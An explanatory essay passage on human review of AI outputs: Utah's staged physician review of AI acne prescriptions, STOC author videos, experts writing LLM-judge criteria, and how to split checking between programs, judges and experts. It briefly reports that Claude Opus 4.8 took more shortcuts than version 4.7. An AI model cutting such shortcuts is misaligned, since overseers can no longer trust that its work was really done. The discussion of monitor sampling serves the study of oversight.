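Utah has approved a review that starts strict and loosens as results come in. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health launched an app there that uses AI to prescribe acne treatments. The app serves patients with mild to moderate acne and refers severe cases to a doctor, as reported by Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

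| Patients | Minimum length | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Four weeks | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 | Eight weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Later patients | None given | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect |

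To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months. It makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and bars it from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's outputs.

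These targets can rule out common problems but not rare ones. If 100 patients have no serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and if 500 have none, it could be as high as 0.6%. The monthly sample can also miss rare flaws. If 13 of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were flawed, a 10% sample would have about a 25% chance of missing all of them.

The 95% target also measures agreement about prescriptions, which are final answers. The physicians could agree with a prescription for a suitable cream even if the AI had misread the photograph. They also see the AI's prescription first, so some of their agreement may be deference. Their agreement would be better evidence if they chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

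Critics of an earlier Utah pilot objected to the loosening of review itself. In that pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that in such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

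Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that Utah's medical licensing board wanted the Doctronic pilot suspended. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter calling for the suspension, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

Reducing review after good results is reasonable as long as the system and its patients stay the same. If the company switches to a new model, the earlier results may no longer apply. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, took more shortcuts than version 4.7. The environmental science team sensibly repeated all the checks on a problem from the beginning whenever an expert repaired it.

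### Videos from authors

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, is testing whether authors understand their own papers. Each submission to the 2027 conference must include a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

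A video of the author explaining an argument is better evidence about the author than about the argument. Someone who has to explain the hardest step will probably read it first and may notice that it fails. But a person could also clearly and confidently explain a wrong formula, such as t = h/g for the time an object takes to fall. A teacher would ask how long a ball takes to fall from 45 m, but someone watching a recording can't ask questions.

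### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

Szymanski and colleagues studied a team that had too little expert time. For 12 weeks in 2025, a researcher worked alongside three developers who were building a chatbot to advise university instructors on teaching. The domain experts were teaching consultants and other education specialists.

The developers first wanted to record real consultations, but that could have discouraged instructors from speaking freely. Instead, they built a simulated instructor, and 18 paid experts typed replies to its questions, producing more than 130 conversations. One expert could manage only two or three conversations in a sitting of 15 to 20 minutes because the questions became repetitive.

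The experts then helped write the criteria for judging the chatbot. The team held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The experts compared an LLM judge's scores with their own opinions and clarified the wording of the criteria where they disagreed. Some lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria. They asked for the criteria in advance, more time to think, and a way to see how each edit changed the judge's scores.

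The experts stopped rating the chatbot's answers because it was too tedious to read each conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a score with a justification. The developers took over the rating because they thought they had learned how the experts would judge. They also used the LLM judge, whose scores could change when they added to its prompt.

The workshops used only nine hours of expert time, and the criteria could then be used on any number of answers. But the developers were not teaching specialists, and the study didn't measure how many errors they or the judge missed. It covers one team at one university, so it is better evidence about what makes reviewing tiring than about which way of organizing a review finds the most flaws. A review team could reasonably send out its form early, keep sessions short and vary the material.

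### Cost and the shortage of reviewers

Expert time is the main resource a review needs. If the experts in the study by Gonzalez and colleagues graded each proof once, they spent about 45 minutes on each. At this rate, 18 outputs would take about 14 hours and 229 about 170 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work. If reviewers catch only half the flaws, the 460 outputs they need would take nearly 350 hours.

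Research proofs take much longer to review. Refereeing each solution in the second batch of First Proof took about one and a half working days of specialists' time, so 229 solutions would take about 350 working days.

Even a well-funded team may not find enough reviewers. Medical Economics (2026) reports a projection that the United States could be short of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. Doctronic argues that automating routine renewals would free physicians for complex cases, but this is true only if reviewing the AI takes less time than doing the work. In the first stage of the acne pilot, two physicians check each prescription that one could have written, so the pilot probably uses more physician time than it saves. It saves time mainly in the third stage, when most prescriptions get no review. A company that needs this saving has a reason to loosen the review early, so the state's written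 approval matters.

### Dividing the work between experts and machines

Ordinary programs should do the checks that need no judgment, such as comparing final answers with the key, redoing arithmetic, checking units and trying a formula on new numbers. A program could compare h/g with √(2h/g) at a thousand heights almost instantly, though someone has to supply the correct formula.

An LLM judge can then look for suspicious steps, collect the citations and propose variations on the question. In the physics experiment, judges did slightly worse when they saw one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, than when they saw whole solutions (average balanced accuracy of 0.614 versus 0.637). One reason may be that every extra decision is another chance of a false alarm. Splitting proofs into blocks helped in the experiment by Barkallah and colleagues, but each block included the premises it needed.

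Experts should decide what to do when an automated check flags a possible flaw. In the environmental science study, the check could only flag a problem as suspect, and an expert then chose whether to repair, regenerate or remove it. This avoids acting on false alarms, but it doesn't catch flaws that the check misses, so experts should also read a random sample of what it passes.

Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 correct answers, and experts confirm flaws in 50 of them. The experts also read 100 of the other 900 and find five with flaws, which suggests about 45 among the 900. The estimated total is 95 flawed answers, or 9.5%, and the judge caught roughly half of them. The experts read 200 answers instead of 1,000, but the estimate is rough, because five flawed answers in a sample of 100 are compatible with anywhere from about 15 to 100 in the 900. If the experts had read only the flagged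 answers, they would have reported a rate of 5% without knowing it was too low.
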